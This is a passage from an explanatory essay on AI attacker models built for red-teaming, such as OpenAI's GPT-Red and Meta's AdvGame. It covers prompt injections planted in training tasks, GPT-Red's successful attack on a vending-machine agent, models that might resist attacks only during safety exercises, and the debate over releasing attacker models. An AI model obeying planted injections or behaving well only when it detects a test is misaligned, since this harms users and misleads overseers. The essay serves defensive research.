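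Developers can reduce the risk by placing attacks in realistic settings. GPT-Red's prompt injections appear in tasks that OpenAI already uses for ordinary training, so a policy model can't resist them by being careful only in special safety exercises. In several examples that OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 labels the planted text malicious or untrusted in its written reasoning and returns to the user's task, without mentioning a test. Recognising an attack is the skill that training against prompt injection should produce. GPT-5.6 also resisted attacks written by people, which suggests that it had learned more than GPT-Red's style. But the scenarios around those attacks were artificial, and the results do not cover harmful requests from ordinary users.

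### Misuse of attacker models

The skills that make an attacker model useful to developers also make it useful to criminals. GPT-Red successfully attacked a working vending-machine agent, which shows that its skill extends beyond simulations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI refuses to release the model outside the company.

By contrast, Paulus and colleagues at Meta published their code for AdvGame and describe the trained attacker as a general-purpose tool that people can use directly on other models. Their attackers have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the risk is smaller than with GPT-Red, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training.

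Nasr and colleagues, who also published attack methods, accept that criminals could misuse their work. They argue that secrecy would be more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear robust. Their results support this, since users of the defences they broke would otherwise have had little reason to doubt the originally reported figures.

That argument is stronger for methods and findings than for a finished attacker model. Researchers can learn from a published attack without having a model that produces new ones. OpenAI took roughly this position with GPT-Red. It described the training and published examples of the model's attacks, but withheld the model. Few outsiders have the computing power to build an equally capable model from the description.

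However, withholding GPT-Red does little to stop people from building weaker attackers. Padmakumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model into an attacker, and the necessary methods are public. Withholding GPT-Red also prevents other developers from training their own models against it. Attacks that imitate a model's reasoning worked on a wide range of models, but OpenAI has reported training only its own models against GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI could help other developers without releasing GPT-Red by running it against their models and giving each developer the attacks that worked.
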